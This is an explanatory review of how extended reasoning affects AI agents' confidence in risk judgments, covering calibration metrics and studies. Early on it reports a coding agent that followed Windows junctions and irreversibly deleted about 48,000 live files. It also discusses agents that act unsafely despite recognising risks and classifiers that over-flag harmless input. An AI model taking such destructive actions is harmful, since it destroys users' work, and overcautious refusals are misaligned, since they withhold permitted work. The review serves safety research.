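# How extended reasoning changes AI agents' confidence in their risk judgments

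## Confidence, risk ratings and how they are scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, often over many steps with nobody watching each one. Some actions can do damage, so developers may want an agent to judge how dangerous an action is before taking it. Many agents now run on reasoning models, which write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The extra reasoning may make the agent's judgment more accurate or only more confident. To tell the difference, readers need to know which judgment a study measured and how the researchers scored it.

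SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (September 2026) describes a simple case of deletion. An agent was working on software for analysing historical stock-options data, and one of its jobs was to rebuild a testing environment. It treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to files in another location, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. It deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes and damaged the project's version history beyond recovery.

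If someone had asked this agent just before the deletion how sure it was, it could have given a 95% probability that its plan would work, 90% confidence that its judgment "this is safe" was right, or a 2% probability that the command would do harm. These numbers are illustrative, and each measures something different.

The probability that the plan works measures only whether the task gets done. An agent that rebuilds a test environment has succeeded even if it deleted live files along the way, and a plan can also fail without doing any harm. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents how likely an agent built on the same model was to complete a programming task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted 77%. They were severely overconfident about success, but this doesn't show whether they would recognise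 a dangerous command.

Confidence in the verdict "this is safe" is more closely related to the probability of harm. If "safe" means "will do no harm", the two add up to 100%, and an agent that reported 90% confidence and a 2% probability of harm would contradict itself. But people also call an action safe when its risk is small enough to accept. An agent with a 5% risk limit could put the risk at 2% and be 99% sure that the action is "safe", while still expecting one in fifty such commands to cause harm.

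Some safety systems train a separate scorer to estimate risk instead of using the agent's own statements. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phone apps, scores each proposed action with a model trained on whether harm occurred, and allows the action if the score is below a threshold. *NEXUS* (2026) scores a whole plan from nine features, such as its length and whether it contains irreversible steps.

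Other risk ratings measure severity, or combine it with likelihood, rather than giving a probability. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a 0–10 scale of harm severity, on which overwriting a scratch file is a 0 and deleting rows from a production database is a 7. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, used a safety score from 0 to 3 that combines likelihood and severity. Researchers can check whether such ratings rank worse actions above milder ones, but they cannot compare the ratings with how often harm occurs, because a 7 on a severity scale does not mean a 70% chance of harm.

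An overconfident agent may be too sure that a command is safe and let harm through, or too sure that it is unsafe and refuse useful work or interrupt people unnecessarily. In an example from *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a text safety classifier's probability for "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned about a harmless input. A report that reasoning "increases overconfidence" therefore does not show whether a system has become more likely to underestimate risk or to overestimate it.

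What an agent states can also differ from what it does. Tang and colleagues found that models recognised more than 98% of risky actions in short abstract descriptions, such as an agent deleting files without checking their importance. When the same models had to act in the corresponding scenarios, they behaved completely safely in fewer than 26% of cases. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found a similar gap in forecasting when twelve models were given questions with unpredictable answers, such as whether a price would rise. The models gave a forecast in 6.5% of cases without a professional-looking data panel and in 54.0% with one, but their stated probabilities barely changed. Neither study measured a stated probability of harm, but both suggest that an agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to its confidence.

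### Reasoning, budgets and where the numbers come from

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer or action. Many kinds of models can produce one on request. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were trained in ways that make their chains longer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models also reason differently, by exploring alternatives, checking their answers and backtracking. An agent can do this repeatedly during a task. For example, Anthropic's Claude models can reason between tool calls and reflect on each result before the next step, according to the company's developer guide *Steering thinking*.

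The thinking budget is the amount of reasoning a model is allowed or told to do, which can differ from the amount it actually does. In Anthropic's earlier guide, *extended thinking*, developers set a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Claude may leave part of a large budget unused. The newer guide replaces the token limit with effort levels from "low" to "max". Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance and says that Claude may skip reasoning on simple requests at the lower levels but always reasons at "max", with no limit on depth.

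Researchers obtain a confidence number in two main ways. The simpler way is to ask the model for it, which gives its stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues, for example, had models choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". This method needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial models whose internals are closed.

The alternative is a score based on token probabilities. Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Chegini and colleagues appended the beginning of a classification to the text, up to where the label belongs, then read off the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" and rescaled them to sum to one. When they allowed reasoning, they read these probabilities after the model had finished its chain of thought.

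Token-based scores can take almost any value, whereas stated confidence tends to fall on a few round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on predicting lifespans and found that most gave rounded figures nearly all the time. If an agent answers "5%" for most commands, no threshold can separate the dangerous commands in that group from the safe ones.

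### Five ways to score a risk rating

When an agent rates N actions, pᵢ is the probability of harm it gives to action i, and yᵢ is 1 if the action does harm and 0 if it does not. The same formulas work for confidence in an answer, with yᵢ = 1 if the answer is right.

A rating is calibrated if it agrees with what happens: of all the actions rated at 10%, one in ten does harm. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The researcher sorts the ratings into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average rating rₖ in each bin with the share fₖ of its actions that did harm, weighting each bin by its number of actions nₖ:

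ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |rₖ − fₖ|

The bars mark an absolute value, so ECE does not show the direction of an error. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. ECE can also depend on the number of bins, so Aggarwal reports it at several bin counts.

The Brier score avoids bins and averages the squared error of each rating:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

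A lower Brier score is better. An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes. Some papers use an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so its values are twice as large.

Log loss uses logarithms in place of squares:

log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Log loss penalizes a confident mistake far more than the Brier score does. If an agent gives a probability of zero to a harm that then occurs, its log loss is infinite. A single case can therefore dominate the result, which is a problem when some labels are wrong, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

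Discrimination is a separate matter from calibration: it is how well the ratings separate harmful actions from harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(p_harmful > p_harmless) + ½ P(p_harmful = p_harmless)

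An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the ratings matters, so dividing them all by ten would not change the AUROC.

In practice a system acts at one threshold. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful actions that the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. Recall at a fixed false positive rate α is the best recall available at any threshold t that keeps false alarms within the limit:

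TPR@FPR = α: the largest TPR(t) for which FPR(t) ≤ α

Chegini and colleagues use this measure with α at 1%, because a safety filter that blocks many harmless requests is of little use.

### One hundred actions, six harms

If an agent rates 100 actions at 1% risk each and 6 of them do harm, its Brier score is (6 × 0.99² + 94 × 0.01²) / 100 = 0.0589. If it had rated each action at 6%, the true average, its score would have been 0.0564. The agent underestimated the risk sixfold, but its Brier score is only about 4% worse.

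Lane explains that a strictly proper score equals the calibration error, minus a credit for telling cases apart, plus the uncertainty in the data. With 6 harms in 100 actions, the uncertainty is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. The credit is zero for both agents because each gives every action the same rating. The calibration error is the squared gap between a 1% rating and the 6% rate of harm, or only 0.0025. When harm is rare, even a large proportional error is a small absolute one, and squaring shrinks it further.

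Log loss shows the difference more clearly, at 0.286 against 0.227. Nearly all of the first agent's loss comes from the six harmful actions.

Suppose a rule requires the agent to ask a human whenever it rates the risk at 5% or more. The agent that says 1% never asks, so all 6 harms occur. The agent that says 6% asks about all 100 actions, which prevents every harm if the human catches every problem. That is a generous assumption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions in a row stop paying close attention.

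Two more agents illustrate what the metrics measure and what they don't. The first gives ten actions a 50% risk of harm, and five of them do harm. It gives the other ninety a 1% risk, and one does harm. The second agent gives fifty harmless actions a 9% risk and the other fifty, which include all six harmful ones, a 3% risk.

| Ratings | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Questions to a human | Harms with no question |
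|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for all | 0.050 | 0.0589 | 0.286 | 0.50 | 0 | 6 |
| 6% for all | 0 | 0.0564 | 0.227 | 0.50 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% for ten, 1% for ninety | 0.001 | 0.0349 | 0.124 | 0.89 | 10 | 1 |
| 9% for fifty, 3% for fifty | 0 | 0.0609 | 0.271 | 0.23 | 50 | 6 |

The last agent has a perfect ECE, yet it asks about fifty harmless actions and lets every harmful one through. Its ratings all fall in the bin between 0 and 10%, where the errors cancel out. The agent with an AUROC of 0.89 is the most useful of the four, but its recall would be zero under a 1% limit on false positives. Five of the ten actions it rates at 50% are harmless, which is 5.3% of all harmless actions, so it could not flag any of the ten under that limit.

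When harm is rare, a small average error can therefore hide a serious one. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) cautions that the Brier score measures calibration poorly for rare outcomes, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) adds that naive systems can outscore others on imbalanced data. An agent that rated all 100 actions at zero risk would have a Brier score of 0.06, far better than the 0.25 it would get by rating them all at 50%. ECE can also mislead. *TCE* (2023) reports several small ECE values for algorithms trained on a heavily imbalanced set of web pages, although none of those algorithms was well calibrated by the paper's own measure.

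### Three kinds of comparison

Results on whether reasoning makes models overconfident conflict, and one possible reason is that the experiments do not all vary the same thing.

Some studies compare reasoning models with other models. Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models with six chat models, but the groups also differ in size, age and developer, and on most question sets the researchers asked both groups to reason step by step. Yoon and colleagues matched models more closely by pairing ones built on the same underlying model. Most of those pairs still differ in their later training, so a gap in calibration could come from that training as well as from the reasoning.

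Other studies switch reasoning on and off in one model. This removes differences in training, but "off" can mean several things. In the work of Chegini and colleagues, the model gives its label straight away, whereas the non-thinking mode of Qwen3, which Yoon and colleagues tested, still writes an ordinary chain of thought. The Qwen3 comparison also needs care because the published figures for its thinking mode match those of a different model, QwQ, in every column, which suggests a copying error. On-off experiments compare some reasoning with little or none, so they do not show what happens when a model that already reasons goes on for longer.

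Only experiments that vary the amount of reasoning within one model test longer deliberation directly. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) uses budgets of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, and defines an overconfidence gap at each budget B as average confidence minus accuracy:

OG(B) = Conf(B) − Acc(B)

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varies the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) compares low and high reasoning settings in models that include OpenAI's o3-mini. Comparisons between nonzero budgets are the most relevant here, because going from zero to a small budget only tests whether having some reasoning differs from having none. A model may not use its whole budget, so two very different budgets can produce reasoning chains of similar length.

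## Whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident about their answers

Most research on reasoning and confidence uses questions with known answers, such as trivia and exam problems, and compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. These experiments test whether reasoning helps a model notice its own mistakes, which an agent needs to do when it judges its own actions, but they do not measure an agent's estimate of harm.

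Across these experiments, a model's confidence is usually more accurate with some reasoning than with none, at least when the model knows enough to work out the answer. There is much less evidence that a long chain of thought improves on a moderate one. On questions the model cannot answer, more reasoning can raise its confidence without making its answers correct.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

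Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. They reported that the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Six of the comparisons rely on the Qwen3 figures that appear to contain a copying error. In the published tables for the other 30, the reasoning model did better on every measure in 26. That makes four exceptions rather than the three reported, because one reasoning model had a slightly worse expected calibration error (ECE) than its counterpart on a set of maths questions (0.105 against 0.094).

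The clearest example is a pair of models built on Qwen2.5-32B. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 71.8%, so the lower ECE did not come from answering more questions correctly. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers one of the two highest confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, although it rarely reported a confidence below 55%.

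To see when the improvement happens, the researchers cut off each chain of thought after 10%, 20% and so on, and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each point. The reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the chain went on, but the non-reasoning models did not. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, the non-reasoning models' Brier scores were best before they wrote any reasoning and worse by the end. Writing out steps was therefore not enough to improve calibration, and the kind of reasoning mattered.

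Yoon and colleagues then looked for the part of the reasoning that helps. They had another model, GPT-4.1, remove particular kinds of text from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains. R1-Distill-Qwen then answered again from the edited versions:

| Chain of thought | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the model's assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
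| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% in every version. When the reasoning chain held only the steps that supported the final answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. This suggests that considering other answers improves calibration much more than a one-sided argument does. The experiment cannot completely separate the effect of considering other answers from the effects of hedging and length, because in the published example the one-sided version also had no hedges and was much shorter.

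The researchers found further support when they showed ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked them to reason the same way. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and Qwen2.5-Instruct's fell from 0.135 to 0.091. Each model was the same before and after, so differences in training cannot explain the change.

The size of the benefit depends on how researchers ask for confidence. The main results use ten labelled confidence levels. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability instead, R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage on TriviaQA almost disappeared (0.184 against 0.195), and the reasoning version of GLM-4 was clearly worse than the ordinary one on NonambigQA (0.306 against 0.217). But the reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in every pair, meaning they were better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, even when their stated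 probabilities were too high. An agent that reports a plain "2% risk" might be overconfident in the same way.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning directly. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen to answer 270 questions, with a fixed reasoning budget for each. If the model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when the budget ran out, they made it answer. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.56, close to chance, to 0.80.

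Accuracy also rose over this range, from 41% to 63%, but that does not explain the whole improvement. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (51% to 53%), but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, meaning that the model's confidence better distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

The model's confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but the model remained overconfident. Its average confidence was about 95% when it was right and still about 80% when it was wrong. The instructions may also have helped, since they told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence and to avoid overestimating it. Much of the gain came from the first few hundred tokens. Yoon and colleagues also used "Wait" to extend reasoning chains that had already finished, and found that the extra reasoning did not necessarily improve calibration further.

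Podolak and Verma argue that the model cannot reliably estimate its own confidence until it has written out some alternatives. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini predict R1-Distill-Qwen's answers by reading its chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about these predictions separated right from wrong answers almost as well as R1-Distill-Qwen's own confidence did (AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851), so most of the useful information was visible in the text.

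Even after reasoning, a model's stated confidence can be less accurate than an estimate drawn from its internal activity. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The probe's estimates of whether the answer was right were much better calibrated than the model's own. Training Qwen3-14B to state confidence levels based on the probe reduced its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those in its training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other questions. This does not contradict Podolak and Verma, because the probe reads the model's state after it has reasoned.

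Judging an action safe also depends on having thought of everything that could go wrong. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, studied a similar problem by asking models to list every valid solution to timetabling and arithmetic puzzles. They compared each model's confidence in its list with the share of valid solutions it had found. On the timetabling puzzles, models that wrote short reasoning chains had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.78 in all three model families tested. Long reasoning reduced the error in all three, but it stayed above 0.56 in the open models.

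Two of the three pairs in this comparison consist of different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Better evidence comes from interrupting a single long chain of reasoning at several points. With more rounds of reflection, the models found more solutions and became less confident that they had found them all, but they were still far too confident. Even with long reasoning, Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the valid timetables, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.77.

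### Questions that reasoning cannot solve

A model can solve a physics problem by reasoning from known principles, but it cannot work out an obscure date it never learned. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that this difference also affects models' confidence. They compared models at three stages of training and asked all of them to reason step by step. The first group had ordinary instruction training, the second had also learned from long chains of thought written by a stronger model, and the third had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results.

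On maths, science and logic problems, calibration generally improved at each stage of training. For the 32-billion-parameter models, expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) on a set of logic puzzles fell from 0.472 to 0.152 after learning from long chains of reasoning, and to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, learning from long chains raised ECE from 0.623 to 0.702, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 0.624. Only the largest pair of models improved on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.324, against 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, and also answered more questions correctly.

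The smaller reasoning models also answered "I don't know" much less often. Across two sets of factual questions, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined to answer 2,492 times, compared with 76 times for the model trained on long reasoning chains. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the long-chain model was right 3.7% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of around 70% to 75%. An agent with the same tendency might run a risky command when it should stop and ask.

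Reasoning does not always make models less cautious. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined to answer factual questions more often than the non-reasoning GPT-4o and was better calibrated. They suggest that the way developers train open reasoning models may cause the loss of caution.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* reports a similar split between kinds of question, this time within the same models. The researchers ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning levels and averaged the results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. The researchers write in their summary that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but both accuracy and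 calibration improved across all the question sets together.

A single action may require an agent to answer both kinds of question. The agent can often work out what a command does by reasoning, but it has to check the computer to find out whether a folder holds the only copy of a file. The agent that deleted 48,000 files needed to know whether a folder was a junction, which it could have learned only by checking.

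### Evidence that larger budgets cause overconfidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* makes the most direct claim that longer reasoning hurts calibration. In its reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches labels such as "medium confidence" to many scientific statements. The researchers hid the labels on 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict them. They ran a similar test on chemicals and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has classified by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer.

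On the climate statements, the model's accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning. It peaked at 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget of 24,576. The model's labels overstated the experts' confidence by an average of 6% without reasoning and 21.3% at 384 tokens. For the IARC classifications, the overstatement rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

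Gemini was asked to predict the experts' labels, not to say how sure it was of each prediction, so these figures do not measure its confidence in its own answers. It could have predicted "very high confidence" while doubting that this was the right label. The result is closer to a biased risk rating. On the cancer data, overconfidence appears to mean that the model rated substances as more certainly carcinogenic than the experts did. An agent with that bias would overestimate danger, so its mistakes would lead to unnecessary refusals more often than to harm.

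The evidence about budgets is also narrower than the paper's conclusion that overconfidence worsens as the model thinks for longer. The increases the researchers quote occur below 400 tokens, less than 2% of the maximum budget. They are good evidence that a little reasoning can bias this kind of judgment, but they provide little evidence about the difference between a moderate chain of reasoning and a very long one.

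The researchers recommend web search over longer reasoning because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3% accuracy on the climate statements with search and 48.7% without it. But the IPCC prints each label in brackets after the statement, so the model could have looked up the answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Its experiment used statistics that do not appear word for word in published sources, and web search made the models' estimates worse overall.

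*Reasoning about Uncertainty* provides different evidence against longer reasoning, which made two models more confident in their mistakes. On questions that a model answered wrongly at every reasoning level, going from low to high reasoning raised o3-mini's ECE by 7 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so the models' confidence rose by the same amounts.

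This selection can make reasoning look worse than it is, because any rise in confidence on these questions counts as an error. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 60 right. With more reasoning, it gives 87% confidence to each and gets 70 right, including the original 60. Its ECE rises from 0.80 to 0.87 on the 30 questions it gets wrong both times, but falls from 0.20 to 0.17 over all 100.

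The rise in confidence still matters for safety. If an agent asks for help only when its confidence is below 85%, the model in this example would have asked about all 30 of its persistent mistakes before the extra reasoning and none of them afterwards. The safeguard would have stopped catching these mistakes even as the model's average calibration improved.

Across all answers, the models reported confidence between 85% and 100% more often at higher reasoning levels, and their answers became less accurate in some parts of that range. Because this evidence does not depend on selecting wrong answers, it is a better reason to worry about overconfidence than the 7-point figure.

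Models can also use more computation to check an existing answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* also tested this by having a fresh copy of the model read the original reasoning and give a new confidence level. When the researchers told the copy to look for flaws, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. A neutral request to reconsider slightly increased the average error across the models.

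Zeng and colleagues also tested a second round of questioning, but within the same conversation. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 to evaluate its own answers on SimpleQA, its ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551. A second review can therefore improve or worsen calibration, depending on the model, the instructions and whether the review takes place in a new conversation.

### Tests on more recent models

Hobor and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at up to three levels of effort. They asked 400 questions about statistics, such as the percentage of a country's people who have high blood pressure. For each question, the models had to give an estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

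The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of reasoning effort, which is severe overconfidence. Across all the models, higher effort led to wider intervals relative to the estimates but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

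Missing answers make the effort levels harder to compare. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its budget before it could reply. At high effort, it answered all of them. Gemini 3 Pro also left about a fifth of the questions unanswered at low effort and none at high effort. The questions these models did answer at low effort tended to be easier, which made low effort look better than it was. Any benefit from extra reasoning could therefore be larger than the results suggest.

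Hobor and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier test, OpenEstimate. Six leading models were overconfident in their numerical estimates, and changing the reasoning effort made little difference. In both cases the problem seems to be missing knowledge, which reasoning alone cannot provide.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, concludes that extended reasoning made calibration worse. Nel asked five models to forecast 300 events from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which took place after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.28 and 0.30 for the other three models. All five were right between 64% and 70% of the time.

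The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because Nel did not test GPT-5.2 at a lower reasoning effort. Two of the other models, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, were also reasoning models. Differences in training could explain the gap just as well as the amount of reasoning could. The May 2026 comparison by Michael and colleagues has the same weakness.

Nel's figures also appear to contain a scoring problem. Nel asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then to give the probability of "yes". A model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer instead. The scoring would have treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes", and counted many correct forecasts as serious mistakes.

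The published counts suggest that other models made the same mistake less often. At least 162 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, 141 of Kimi K2's and 111 of Qwen3's combined "no" with a number of 50 or more, compared with at least 14 of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude's much lower ECE may be partly because it followed the instructions more often.

Nel also reports each model's average confidence in the more likely outcome, which largely avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 80.1% confidence and 65.3% accuracy, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for Qwen3, 12 for Kimi K2, 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.5. All five models were overconfident on this measure, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst.

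The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones. The methods matter more than the rankings, because the same mistakes in design or scoring could affect tests of any model.

### How accuracy changes the picture

ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence, which explains part of the remaining disagreement. If a model gives 85% confidence for almost every answer, its ECE will be low on easy questions and high on hard ones, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* fit this pattern. For three of the four models tested, accuracy on a set of questions almost entirely predicted ECE, though the link was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

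In Zeng and colleagues' tests on competition maths, training on long chains of reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9.7% to 65.7% and lowered its ECE from 0.752 to 0.240. If the model had reported 85% confidence on every answer, the accuracy gain alone would have lowered its ECE to about 0.19. The lower ECE is therefore not evidence by itself that the model had become better at judging its answers. The rise in AUROC from 0.695 to 0.813 is better evidence.

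The most convincing evidence that reasoning improves calibration comes from results in which accuracy barely changed, such as Yoon and colleagues' on TriviaQA and Podolak and Verma's on factual questions. The strongest evidence that it causes overconfidence comes from difficult factual questions, on which extra reasoning adds few correct answers and can make models more confident in wrong ones.

None of these experiments measured an agent's stated probability that its own action would do harm. The table shows what each one compared and measured.

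| Study | Comparison | Quantity measured | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning models and matched non-reasoning models | Stated confidence in an answer | Better calibration in most cases; smaller or reversed gains with plain probabilities |
| Podolak and Verma | One model with fixed budgets | How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers | Large improvement, much of it in the first few hundred tokens |
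| Guan and colleagues | Short and long reasoning, mostly in different models | Confidence in a list of solutions, against the share found | Less overconfidence, but still severe in open models |
| Zeng and colleagues | Models at different stages of training | Stated confidence in an answer | Better on reasoning problems; worse or unchanged on facts for smaller models |
| *Reasoning about Uncertainty* | Low, medium and high reasoning in two models | Stated confidence in an answer | Better on average; worse on difficult facts and persistent mistakes |
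| *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* | One model with budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens | Predictions of experts' confidence labels | Labels became too high at small budgets |
| Hobor and colleagues | Up to three effort levels in nine models | How often 95% intervals contain the true value | No consistent effect |
| Nel | Five different models | Stated probability of future events | Unclear, because the models differ and the scoring appears faulty |

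## How reasoning can raise confidence without adding evidence

Unless an agent runs a command or reads a file, its chain of thought adds no new information about the world and draws only on its instructions, earlier results and what it learned in training. Reasoning can still justify a change in confidence, because the model may not yet have worked out what that information implies.

For example, an agent might be about to run a clean-up script that deletes a folder whose location is stored in a variable. The script looks routine at a glance, and the agent puts the risk at 3%. It then traces the script line by line and finds that an earlier step leaves the variable empty, so the command would delete files from the top of the disk. The agent should now be almost certain of harm, although it has observed nothing new.

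Comparing an agent's average risk rating over many actions before and after reasoning can show whether reasoning has distorted the ratings. If the ratings are calibrated both times, the two averages should match, because each equals the share of actions that do harm. Reasoning should raise some ratings and lower others. If 6% of actions do harm and reasoning moves the average rating from 6% to 2%, reasoning has led the agent to underestimate risk. The check doesn't work for confidence in an answer, because reasoning can change the answer and make it more likely to be right.

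### Counting one reason several times

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the action is safe than if it is unsafe. With three independent pieces of evidence, the calculation is:

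odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

An agent that is 60% sure a deletion is safe has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. It then writes three reasons to go ahead: the folder's name is "cache", programs can rebuild cached files, and people don't keep important work in a cache. If it treats each reason as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, and its confidence to 92%.

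All three reasons depend on the folder's name. If the name is misleading, none of them holds, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. That would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If the agent had already considered the name when it arrived at 60%, its confidence should have stayed at 60%. A language model may not do this calculation explicitly, but a long chain of thought gives it many chances to restate a reason and treat the repetition as further evidence.

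*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested how listing reasons affects people's confidence in their answers to two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered one set of questions normally. For a second set, they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer. This made them much better calibrated, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they were 90% or 100% sure of.

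In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer, then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence. Only the group that wrote just a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated. Writing only a supporting reason made no difference, which Koriat and colleagues took as a sign that people already look for support without being told to. Writing one of each helped slightly, but not significantly. The researchers noticed that people in this group often wrote objections that only qualified their supporting reason.

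These results suggest that one-sided reasoning leaves overconfidence in place, but don't show that it makes overconfidence worse. One extra supporting reason did not make people any surer, though a model's chain of thought can contain dozens. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) also reports that the first result has been hard to repeat. In its two experiments, overconfidence fell when people were asked to judge each answer separately, as if they had not seen the other. Both methods make people consider the answer they rejected. In a similar way, backtracking seemed to help the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested.

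### Why a single chain hides disagreement

A model can reach different conclusions when it reasons about the same action more than once. If six of ten sampled chains of thought end with 95% confidence that the action is safe and four end with 5%, the average is 59%. Someone who reads only one chain sees a confident conclusion and cannot tell that the model is close to undecided.

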